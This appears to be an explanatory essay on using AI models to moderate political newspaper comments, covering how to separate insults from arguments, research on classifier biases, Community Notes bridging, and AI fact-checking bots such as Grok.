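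The latest ruling in the Florida case rejects the broadest version of that argument. In *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026), issued in June, the judge wrote that the First Amendment applies when human judgement and AI both shape what users see. How a platform uses AI may still affect how much regulation the courts will allow. The judge also thought Florida's consistency requirement was probably too vague to enforce, because "consistency is often in the eye of the beholder". *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge sent the case to a non-jury trial in September. No outcome appears to have been reported.

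In May 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, announced a rule that would require platforms to let users choose outside moderators. In *moody v. netchoice*, Masnick and Barthold object that this misreads the Supreme Court's *Moody* decision, which protects a platform's own moderation from state control. The decision does not prevent platforms from offering that choice voluntarily.

### Human-rights standards elsewhere

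Many other democracies give more weight to dignity and less to unrestricted speech. Theocharis and colleagues note that Germany bans hate speech, Holocaust denial and personal insult even when no harm is imminent, and that the UK criminalises some threatening or abusive speech. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as hate speech. It also requires platforms to consider users' freedom of expression when they enforce their terms, so removing more content is not always safer.

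Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides a common test for restrictions on speech. They must be set out clearly, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The treaty binds governments, but the Oversight Board applies the same test to Meta. A rule consisting only of "no hateful comments" would have difficulty meeting the clarity requirement, since Colin could not have known in advance whether he was breaking it. The test is less helpful for choosing between Dana's rule and Colin's, because a clear version of either could serve a legitimate aim, and people would still disagree about whether it was necessary.

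A British employment case suggests a way to separate belief from conduct. In *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), an appeal tribunal held that equality law protects the belief that sex is immutable, but does not give people who hold it a general licence to misgender others, which can amount to harassment depending on the circumstances. The case concerned the workplace and does not determine what a newspaper should publish. A forum that took the same approach would allow Colin's opinion about the pool and look at how he treated Dana, for instance whether he kept calling her "he" across threads after she asked him to stop.

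## How should a comment that mixes an insult with an argument be handled?

People's opinions are easiest to separate from their conduct when a comment contains only one of the two, but many contain both. Suppose the newspaper reports that the city may cap rents, and Ben writes in support. Ruth replies, "Only an idiot could back this rent cap. Stockholm's queue for a flat runs to years, and you never answer that."

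The first sentence is an insult. It names nobody, but Ben has just backed the cap, so Ruth is in effect calling him an idiot. A ban on personal attacks should cover it. If she had posted the same sentence directly under the article, it would have insulted a whole group, as Marta's comment did. The claim about Stockholm, like Marta's crime figure, breaks no conduct rule even if it is false. Whether anyone should check it is a separate question. The last part criticises Ben, but only for how he has debated. Readers can scroll up and see whether he answered. If he did, Ruth is being unfair, and he can point to his answer.

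A matching comment from Ben's side should get the same rulings:

| Part | Ruth, against the cap | Ben, for the cap | Ruling on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | "Only an idiot could back this rent cap." | "Only an idiot could oppose this rent cap." | Breaks the ban on personal attacks |
| Factual claim | "Stockholm's queue for a flat runs to years" | "London's rents swallow half a nurse's pay" | Breaks no conduct rule |
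| Complaint about the debate | "you never answer that" | "you never answer that" | Breaks no conduct rule |

The forum should compare the rulings part by part. A model might remove Ruth's comment because of the insult and Ben's because of "you never answer that". The two removals would look consistent even though the reasons for them were different.

### People, views and groups

"This rent cap is idiotic" is about as rude as Ruth's first sentence, but it attacks a policy. A forum that removed it would be protecting the policy from contempt, which comes close to a content rule. *Beyond Incivility* (Rossini, 2022) cites research in which people rated attacks on someone's character as more uncivil than attacks on an opponent's policy positions.

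Insults to groups fall in between. "Landlords are parasites" will offend only some people in the thread. The newspaper could forbid insults to any group that includes someone taking part, or protect only groups defined by traits such as religion or ethnicity. It could also allow more abuse of the housing minister than of Ben, since the minister holds power and isn't in the thread. Any of these rules could work, but the newspaper has to state in the policy prompt which one applies.

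### When someone's character matters

Criticism of a person can be a legitimate part of an argument. An argument that attacks the arguer is called *ad hominem*. Its basic form, according to Walton (2010) in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, is that a person has a bad character, so we should not accept their argument. This can be reasonable, for example when a lawyer questions a witness's honesty, because the value of the testimony depends on it. To judge such an argument, Walton suggests asking how good the evidence for the accusation is, whether character is relevant to the discussion, and whether the critic concludes that the argument is worthless or only that the person's word should count for less.

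Ruth's "idiot" fails the first two. She offers no evidence, and Ben's intelligence has no bearing on how long people wait in Stockholm. But suppose Ben had written, "I've managed flats for twenty years, and trust me, no landlord will sell up." He would be asking readers to rely on his experience and honesty. If Ruth replied with a link to last month's thread, where he said he had never managed a property, she would be attacking his honesty, which he had made relevant himself. A moderator who removed her reply would be protecting him from a fair challenge.

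In Walton's main example, the New York chef Rocco DiSpirito supported a boycott of Canadian seafood to protest the seal hunt, which he considered inhumane. Representatives of the sealers called him a hypocrite because he served foie gras, which is made from the livers of force-fed geese. The charge gives people a reason to doubt his sincerity, but it doesn't show that the hunt is humane. A moderator doesn't have to decide how much it proves. "Hypocrite" is a harsh word, but the sealers backed it with a specific inconsistency that readers could judge for themselves.

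In Walton's *Ad Hominem Arguments*, personal attacks come in five kinds. The examples and rulings here are invented, for a forum that bans personal attacks:

| Kind | Example | Possible ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | "You're an idiot." | Strike out |
| Circumstantial | "You call second homes a scandal, and you own two." | Leave |
| Bias | "You're a landlord, so of course you oppose it." | Leave, unless it reveals something private |
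| Poisoning the well | "Ignore anything a landlord posts here." | Warn |
| Tu quoque ("you too") | "You object to insults, but you called me a liar yesterday." | Leave |

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with ad hominem arguments. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, rejects the textbook view that they form a distinct fallacy. But in research that Garssen describes in *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks*, ordinary people consistently judged clear cases of abuse to be unreasonable moves in a discussion. A moderator does not need to settle the philosophical dispute, because a bad argument breaks no conduct rule. It only needs to check whether the criticism bears on something the person has said or done in the debate.

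### Rudeness and intolerance

Rossini treats incivility, or rudeness, as a matter of tone, so removing the swear word or name-calling would make a comment civil without changing its substance. Ruth's reply fits this description, since her point about Stockholm survives without "idiot". Intolerance is a matter of substance. It demeans people for who they are, denies them rights or encourages violence against them. One of Rossini's examples, the claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, contains no rude words.

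Rossini had coders label 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, taken from Facebook and news sites, to see how often rudeness and intolerance occur together. Out of every 1,000 comments, about 378 were rude and 78 were intolerant, but only 41 were both. A moderator that removed every rude comment would therefore have taken down 337 that were not intolerant and left up 37 that were. The news sites had already moderated their comments, so people may have written more intolerant ones than the coders saw.

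To exclude the claim about welfare and voting, a forum needs a content rule, and has to defend it as one.

### What a toxicity score loses

A toxicity classifier would give Ruth's whole reply a single score. The word "idiot" would raise that score, but "This idiotic cap will empty the city" might score about the same even though it attacks no one.

A toxicity score also doesn't show whom a comment attacks. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (Lee and Kim, 2026) studied 1.85 million comments posted after a US presidential debate. People who commented on both liberal and conservative channels had nearly the same average toxicity score (0.247) as people who commented only on liberal channels (0.252). But among people who repeatedly posted highly toxic comments, 29.3% of those who commented on both kinds of channel mainly attacked liberals, compared with 6.9% of those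 who commented only on liberal channels.

Lee and Kim used GPT-4.1 to identify the targets, with separate categories for politicians, their supporters, parties and social groups. On a measure where 1 means identical lists of targets, it scored 0.72 against human coders, who scored 0.87 against each other. So a language model can often identify whom a comment targets, which the toxicity score leaves out, though it makes more mistakes than people do.

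Labels that mix tone with substance can also miss political intolerance. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 memes from a widely used collection that had classed each meme only as "hateful" or not. Of these, 13% were rude but tolerant, and 6% were intolerant but civil. The old "hateful" label covered 92% of the racist memes but only 35% of the 63 that showed political intolerance, for example by treating opponents' views as illegitimate. A model trained on the old labels would probably miss much of that intolerance. When Herrmann and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about tone and substance separately, it was right about rudeness 74% of the time and about intolerance 81% of the time. Memes combine pictures with text, so a model may do better on written comments.

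### Remove, strike out, ask for a rewrite, warn or leave

Removing Ruth's whole reply gets rid of the insult, but it also spares Ben from answering the point about Stockholm. Removing a whole comment makes sense when it contains a threat or someone's home address, or when nothing would be left without the insult.

If the moderator strikes out only the first sentence, Ruth's argument stays in the thread while people are reading it. The method works less well when the insult and the argument share a sentence. A moderator can't cleanly strike the insult from "Only an idiot would deny that Stockholm's queue runs to years" without removing the claim or rewriting it for Ruth.

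Asking Ruth to rewrite her comment lets her choose the wording. The newspaper might hide the comment until she does, but if she has gone to bed, readers won't see her point that night. It could instead remove the insult immediately and invite her to replace it. Some forums suggest a rewording before the comment appears, which is more like facilitation than a ruling.

A warning leaves the comment intact, so a mistaken warning does the commenter little harm. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) cites a field experiment in which generic warnings reduced later hateful posts, while replies that a language model tailored to each post could increase toxicity. This is a reason to keep warnings short and standard, although the experiment dealt with hateful posts, which are a more serious problem than Ruth's "idiot".

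The moderator can also leave the comment alone, which is right if the forum allows rough language between readers or if Ruth was attacking the policy.

### Striking out insults on Ravelry

For years, moderators of Big Issues Debate, the Ravelry group where conservatives complained of bias, struck out offending words in posts. They almost always left both the crossed-out words and the rest of the post legible, and the group expected them to give a reason without signing it. They could suspend repeat offenders for 24 hours or ban them for longer, but they deleted whole posts only in extreme cases of spam and in one thread reserved for questions to the moderators.

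Shen and colleagues reproduce a post in which moderators had crossed out a passage, although more readers had marked the post "agree" than "disagree". The post's popularity and argument were still visible after the strike-out. Moderators accepted swearing, and members often quoted slurs to discuss them. But moderators also acted on sarcasm, striking out remarks such as "You would make a great politician".

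Leaving the words legible also let others check the moderators' work. Shen and colleagues could compare what moderators had crossed out with what they had let pass, whereas researchers studying YouTube could see only that a comment had been removed. But the target can still read the insult, so a forum would do better to hide slurs and private details and show a note in their place.

The group's vague rules caused problems that strike-outs could not fix. One member asked for "clear, unambiguous rules" instead of appeals to be civil. The rule "Debate the topic, not the person" might cover Ruth's "you never answer that", because remarks questioning or dismissing what another member had said were among those most often linked to moderation. A forum that wants to allow such complaints should include one as an example in its policy prompt.

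### Can a model find the insult?

To strike out an insult, a model has to find where it begins and ends. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) compared the words that models marked as toxic with the words that trained students marked. The first column shows how many of the words marked by the model the students also marked, and the second shows how many of the words marked by the students the model found.

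| Model | Marked words that were right | Toxic words found |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, trained on the students' examples | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 45% |

If used to strike out toxic words, GPT-4o would have removed many harmless ones too, and Claude would have left in more than half of the toxic ones. Most models did worse when only part of a sentence was toxic, which is when strike-outs have to be precise. Asking models to reason first gave mixed results.

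Newer models probably do better, but the students' agreement scored only 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so often there was no single right answer for a model to find. The task may be easier in a narrower setting. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) reports that a tool trained on programmers' comments about each other's code scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on the same kind of task. The review notes that marked words let a human reviewer find the problem immediately, but it found no controlled studies in software engineering of whether they improve decisions.

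A forum can avoid some of these errors by striking out whole sentences. This works for Ruth's reply, and a sentence with a visible gap in the middle is often unreadable anyway.

### "You", and the rest of the thread

Ruth's complaint exposes another weakness, a bias against comments that address someone as "you". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments, and all seven had this bias to some extent. Among comments that most raters had not called toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but not "They're lecturing a fence post".

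The raters were judging toxicity, though, and a conduct rule can be stricter. None of them objected to "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which many forums would treat as a personal attack. Some of the rulings counted as Haiku's mistakes would therefore be correct under such a rule. But when Yue and Vance asked specifically about personal attacks on Wikipedia discussion pages, Haiku still flagged harmless comments containing "you" 7.8 percentage points more often than other harmless comments. A moderator with this bias penalises people for answering each other, and would be too quick to strike out "you never answer that".

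The model needs the thread to determine whether "only an idiot" refers to Ben and whether he has answered the point about Stockholm. But more context doesn't reliably improve its rulings. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier studies of the effect of context. Some found that it made no difference or made results worse, while others found gains of 2 to 6 points in accuracy scores. In *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025), adding details such as the forum's rules, the article's title and the user's history did not significantly improve the rulings of GPT-3.5, now an old model.

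In Yue and Vance's tests, showing Haiku the comment being answered slightly increased its tendency to over-flag later replies. People seem to react differently. One group of raters who saw the earlier comment called only 1.2% of a set of replies toxic, while the original raters, who had seen the replies alone, called 7.2% toxic.

*Fine-grained Verbal Attack Detection via a Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer Framework* (Zheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the thread more selectively. The system first looks for an open attack in the comment alone, because irrelevant context can confuse a model. It adds the comments above and looks for a hidden attack only if it finds no open one. Roughly a third of the attacks in the paper's collection of about 26,000 Chinese comments were hidden. When the task was divided this way, small models matched or beat much larger ones. A forum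 might use the same order and consult the thread for specific questions, such as whom "you" refers to.

### Sarcasm, quotation and provocation

Suppose Ben replies, "Ruth says only an idiot could back this. Charming." He repeats the insult to object to it, so a moderator that reacts to the word "idiot" would punish him instead of Ruth. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested this distinction on 144 sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half used a slur against women and half condemned its use, and the researchers masked the slurs so that a classifier had to rely on the surrounding words. The best of several simple classifiers flagged none of the 72 sentences that condemned the slur, but missed 14 of the 72 that used it. The test was small and included no language models, so it mainly shows that the surrounding words carry much of the information a moderator needs.

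A policy prompt can ask the model directly how a word is being used. The prompts in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat reclaimed slurs, require the model to say whether a word appears in a quotation, as sarcasm, in a reply to abuse or in a discussion of the word itself. The model may still answer incorrectly, and all the models that Selvaganapathy and Nasim tested failed on irony.

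A moderator needs to know the order of events to judge provocation. If Ben had called Ruth heartless three times before she called him an idiot, a moderator who saw only her reply wouldn't know he had provoked her. His provocation is a reason to rule on his comments too and to treat her more leniently, although it doesn't make "idiot" acceptable. There is less evidence on whether models can take provocation into account than on whether they can handle sarcasm or quotation.

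### Do civility rules favour the polished?

Ruth can probably make her argument without the word "idiot". A tenant who received an eviction notice that morning, or someone writing in a second language, may find it harder to stay polite. A landlord practiced in formal debate can express just as much contempt without using a forbidden word. Rossini points out that people in power have long called protesters uncivil to dismiss them.

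Rudeness and reasoning also tend to go together. In the Brazilian comments, people were about 61% more likely to be rude when they gave reasons for an opinion, perhaps partly because longer comments have room for both. Politicians are often rude too. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* found at least some incivility in about 22% of 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. A forum that banned all rudeness would hold an evicted tenant to a stricter standard than many legislators meet.

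The opposing argument is that unchecked insults silence people too. According to research that Rossini cites, rude debate attracts people who enjoy conflict and puts off those who avoid it. A forum without a civility rule is therefore also biased, towards thick-skinned people. *A Crisis of Civility?* (Gao, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that when conversations in online political communities started uncivil, they tended to become more so, though different kinds of incivility affected people's later participation differently.

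This evidence supports a ban on attacking other participants better than a ban on harsh language. Under the narrower rule, the tenant can still call the policy idiotic and the minister a disgrace. The rule may also affect relatively few people. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* found that about 20% of users wrote roughly 80% of the uncivil tweets in its US data. If the tenant does insult Ruth, a strike-out removes one sentence and leaves the account of the eviction in place.

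If a forum went further and excused justified anger, the moderator would have to take a side on rents to decide whose anger was justified. It is safer to respond mildly to everyone's first offence. Even then, public strike-outs will accumulate against people who write bluntly. On Ravelry, members whom moderators had recently disciplined more often were more likely to be disciplined again, even after Shen and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of remark the members made. The moderators may have watched these members more closely, or the adjustment may have missed some of their rudeness.

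### A procedure for mixed comments

Put together, the distinctions suggest these steps for an AI moderator:

1. Split the comment into parts that each make one point.
2. Identify the target of each part: a participant, a group, a public figure, a view or someone's conduct in the debate. Use the thread to work out who "you" is.
3. Check whether the author is using the offending words, quoting them, joking or answering abuse.
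4. Apply the written rule to each part. If a part criticises a person, ask whether it bears on something they said or did in the debate, and whether the author gives evidence.
5. Write a matching comment from the other side, rule on it separately and compare the results part by part. If they differ, send the case to a person.
6. Choose the mildest response that deals with the breach. Strike out the sentence if the rest can stand alone, ask for a rewrite if the insult and the argument share a sentence, and remove the comment if it contains a threat or nothing else.
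7. Show the author which words broke which rule, and keep the original text.

In Ruth's case, the moderator would strike through her first sentence, add a short note citing the ban on personal attacks, and leave her question to Ben about Stockholm intact.

Every step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. If it gets each of the first four right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The fifth step will catch some mistakes, but not those the model makes on both comments, such as treating every "you" as an attack. It also roughly doubles the cost.

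The fourth step requires the moderator to judge more than conduct. To decide whether Ben's past as a property manager is relevant, the moderator has to understand his argument, and its own view of rent caps could influence the decision. When relevance is in doubt, leaving the criticism up at least lets Ben reply.

Striking out only the insult also does little to deter people from writing more. If Ruth learns that she will lose only the offending sentence, she can open every comment with an insult, and Ben may read it before the moderator acts. The forum can count strike-outs and suspend people who collect too many, but then small errors in marking insults add up to a serious penalty. A person should therefore review each strike-out before any suspension. Nobody appears to have tested a procedure like this from start to finish on political comments, so a forum that adopts it should have people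 from both sides check a sample of the results, including comments the model left unchanged.

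## Should the moderator rule on disputed facts?

After the moderator strikes out Ruth's insult, her claim that people wait years for a flat in Stockholm is still in the thread, and Ben may ask whether it is true. The claim can be checked because Stockholm's housing agency publishes waiting times. Ruth and Ben could both accept its figures without changing their minds about the rent cap.

If Ruth then adds that rent control caused the queue, she is interpreting evidence. Two economists could agree on every waiting time and still disagree about how much of the queue comes from controlled rents and how much from slow building or a growing population. A moderator could describe the main studies, but a verdict of "true" or "false" would hide a disagreement among experts.

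Ben answers that a family that has lived on a street for thirty years has a stronger claim to stay than a newcomer has to move in. This is a value judgement, so data on waiting times cannot refute it.

### How a verdict can take a side

Political claims often mix facts with values. For example, whether "rent caps don't work" is true depends on what the caps are for. The evidence may favour Ben if the moderator takes the claim to mean that caps fail to protect current tenants from rent rises, and Ruth if it means that caps fail to get more flats built. Either verdict could be accurate, but by choosing a meaning, the moderator would be deciding whether current tenants matter more than people still looking for a flat, which is what Ruth and Ben are arguing about.

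Choosing which claims to check can also favour one side. If the moderator checks Ruth's claim about Stockholm but not Ben's claim that London rents take half a nurse's pay, Ruth looks like the one who needs correcting, even if her figure turns out to be right.

The choice of sources matters too, because a tenants' union and a landlords' association can each supply correct figures that support opposite conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in US midterm races. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in its search results for 39% of answers. Sources can also be left out for reasons unrelated to politics. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often had to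 wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official had already said.

### Asking Grok who is right

On X, anyone can tag Grok in a thread to request a fact-check and get a public answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar account. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests made to the two bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

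*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads. Nearly 18% asked Grok to verify something, and another 12.5% fell into a category the researchers called debate, which includes questions like "Who is right?" *Fact-check?* (2026) notes that some people tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post rather than to get an answer.

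People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. But people in both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. The requests are not a random sample of posts, so the ratings don't measure how often each party gets its facts wrong. As with uneven flagging, even a bot that never made a mistake could correct one party more often because people asked about its posts more often.

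Renault and colleagues compared Grok and Perplexity with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched them 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok available to developers through its API did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly different from that among the fact-checkers themselves.

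Newer figures from the same researchers, cited in *Fact-check?*, cover 1,555,275 requests and include ratings of 188 posts. On those posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. By this measure Grok is almost as good as a second professional, but if trained fact-checkers disagree about four posts in ten, many of the posts people ask about may not have a simple answer. That is a reason to be cautious about verdicts in general. In the earlier version of the study, Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

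Both sets of figures are for bots from 2025, but newer ones still make mistakes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. More than one repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. Participants' reactions split by party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A forum that uses a well-known chatbot as its fact-checker may therefore take on the chatbot's political reputation, however good its answers are.

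Grok also replies quickly, with a median time of 2.7 minutes in the data from Bobek and colleagues. But the median reply had only 44 views, so it was closer to a private answer than a public correction. If a newspaper pinned the same answer under Ruth's comment, everyone reading the thread would see it, so a correct answer would be more useful and a wrong one more harmful.

### Fact-checkers with a political slant

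*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested what happens when the fact-checker openly leans one way. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was told to express left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both had to start with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cite a fact-checking organisation such as Snopes where possible.

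The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a bot about each one, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used both bots, and in the second, 293 people chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Used both bots | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
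| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People mostly followed the bot's verdict, even when they opposed its politics. The bot's leaning mattered mainly when it correctly confirmed a headline that suited the other side. Trust then rose less if the participant saw the bot as politically distant. When participants could choose a bot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

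Participants also followed wrong verdicts. Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it, so the bot's value depends on how often it is right. Leaving out "unverifiable" verdicts, the average gain in the first study would be 0.70 points at 88% accuracy on true headlines (0.88 × 0.93 − 0.12 × 0.96), and 0.08 at 55%. The bots in the experiment got between 80% and 91% of true headlines right, probably helped by the fact-checking sites. According to He and colleagues, an older study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), used a version of ChatGPT that labelled only 15% of true headlines as true.

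"Unverifiable" was not a neutral answer either, because it lowered trust in false headlines in both studies and in true headlines in the first. A moderator that says it could not verify a claim may reduce trust in the claim more than one that never checked it.

The experiment by He and colleagues measured trust in headlines whose truth was already settled. It did not measure whether a slanted explanation, attached to a correct verdict, also changed people's opinions on the policy. This gap matters for Ruth and Ben because such an explanation would be the most likely way for a fact-checker to settle a dispute about values without anyone noticing.

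### Letting opponents approve the correction

X's Community Notes system takes the final decision away from any single fact-checker. It began as a pilot in January 2021 and works roughly like this:

1. A contributor proposes a short note on a post, usually with a link to a source.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
3. Software estimates each rater's viewpoint from how they rated earlier notes. Nobody states a party, but the estimates line up closely with left and right.
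4. The software works out how much of the note's support comes from raters' viewpoints, and scores the note on what is left.
5. If the score passes a threshold, X shows the note to everyone. Otherwise only contributors can see it.

The fourth step is bridging. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes on Ruth's comment. Note A says Stockholm's queue is a landlords' talking point. Note B gives the agency's average waiting time and a link.

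| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Approval overall | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 78% | 0.525 |
| Note B | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70% | 0.70 |

A majority vote would choose note A. To see why bridging chooses note B, give left-leaning raters a viewpoint v of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, and describe each note's approval as

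approval = a + b × v

Here b measures how much approval depends on viewpoint, and a is the approval that remains after removing the effect of viewpoint. For note A, a is 0.525 and b is −0.425, which gives approval of 0.95 on the left and 0.10 on the right. For note B, a is 0.70 and b is 0. The system ranks notes by a, so another thousand left-leaning supporters would not raise note A's rank. With a threshold of 0.6, only note B would appear.

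X's real algorithm places raters along a continuous scale, allows for some raters being more generous than others, and pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a further safeguard that blocks a note if its early ratings are sharply polarised, even if most are positive.

Bridging measures agreement rather than truth, but the notes researchers have examined were mostly accurate. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, cite a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. They also cite a finding that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

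The bigger problem is that many notes appear too late or never appear. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that notes have typically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. As with Stray's standard of equal approval, one side can block a note by refusing to approve it. DiResta describes a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials disputed it, and people and bots proposed notes, but none passed the rating process. Before the 2026 midterms, the ratings company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the posts it had identified as making false election claims carried no note, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged*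 (2026).

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to publish proposed notes on X, though people still rate them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such system for three months. It searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources across the political spectrum, then decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. Together, these notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

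On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, so the preference for AI notes was weaker on the right, but no group rated them lower than the human notes.

Despite the better ratings, X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the gap. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so they usually started later, and the median AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. Li and Bakker then rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been displayed could have been due to chance.

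Raters who found fault with a note were less likely to call it argumentative or biased if an AI had written it (15.4%, against 22.3% for human notes). They were more likely to say an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the system had treated a joke or a personal opinion as a claim to correct. A moderator that made this mistake might attach statistics to Ben's remark about families who have lived on a street for thirty years.

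R Street looked at all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found a much larger advantage for AI. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes overall, and 15.8% and 5.7% on political subjects. The apparent conflict with Li and Bakker may arise because AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything, including much cryptocurrency spam. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, so their result is the better guide to the quality of the writing.

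X's rules for AI writers could also affect which claims they check. An AI writer whose notes succeed 10% of the time can submit 50 a day, and one that reaches 20% can submit 500. Miller and colleagues explain that X's own system predicts which posts are likely to earn a displayed note and starts with those. This saves raters' time, but it gives any AI writer a reason to skip false claims about which the two sides will disagree. AI writers also cannot mark a post as "not misleading", so they can correct Ruth but not confirm that she was right.

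DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts running X's system wrote 55% of the notes displayed on X in September 2026. People with different views still have to approve each note, but one company's software now chooses the claim, wording and sources for most of the notes readers see. There may also be too few people writing and rating notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that both activities declined in the three months after Grok arrived on X.

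### Silence, context or a verdict

A forum can tell its moderator to stay silent on facts, to add sourced context, or to declare claims true or false.

Silence is the right policy on values, and on facts it does little harm when other readers are already checking the claims, as Owen did by linking to the police figures. But it favors people who invent statistics, because making up a number takes seconds and finding the real one may take an hour. A moderator also can't avoid every factual question. To decide whether Ruth's attack on Ben's honesty is fair, it has to check whether he really said last month that he had never managed a property.

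Context notes suit checkable facts that matter to the argument, and contested evidence if the note presents the main competing findings. Under Ruth's comment, the moderator could give the agency's latest average wait, with the date and a link, and add that the figure doesn't show what caused the queue. It wouldn't need to say whether her comment is true. Such notes can still drift into commentary. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found this in the notes that replaced professional fact-checkers on Meta's platforms in the US.

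To keep the choice of claims fair, the newspaper could let any reader request a note. The moderator could also check comparable claims from both sides of a thread together, so that Ben's claim about the nurse gets the same attention as Ruth's about the queue. The newspaper could use side-swapped pairs to test the decision to add a note, as well as its wording. A local paper probably can't copy X's bridging system, because a note effectively needs at least ten ratings from people whose earlier ratings show where they stand. A few regular readers from each side could approve the wording instead, though this would be slow and they could still block an accurate note.

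Verdicts are easier to notice than context, and the experiment by He and colleagues shows that people act on them. But their bots always gave an explanation with the verdict, so the results don't show whether the explanation alone would have worked as well. The case for a verdict is strongest when an official source settles the question and an error could do immediate harm. If a comment gives the wrong closing time for polling stations, the moderator should say plainly that the time is wrong and link to the election office.

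Breaking rumours need more caution. DiResta points out that some rumours turn out to be true, and that when a video shows a poll worker doing something odd, someone usually has to find out what happened. Until someone does, the moderator can report what officials have confirmed and when, without labelling the claim "unverifiable".

The forum should also keep these notes separate from its penalties, so that a correction of Ruth's figure doesn't count towards a suspension for personal attacks.

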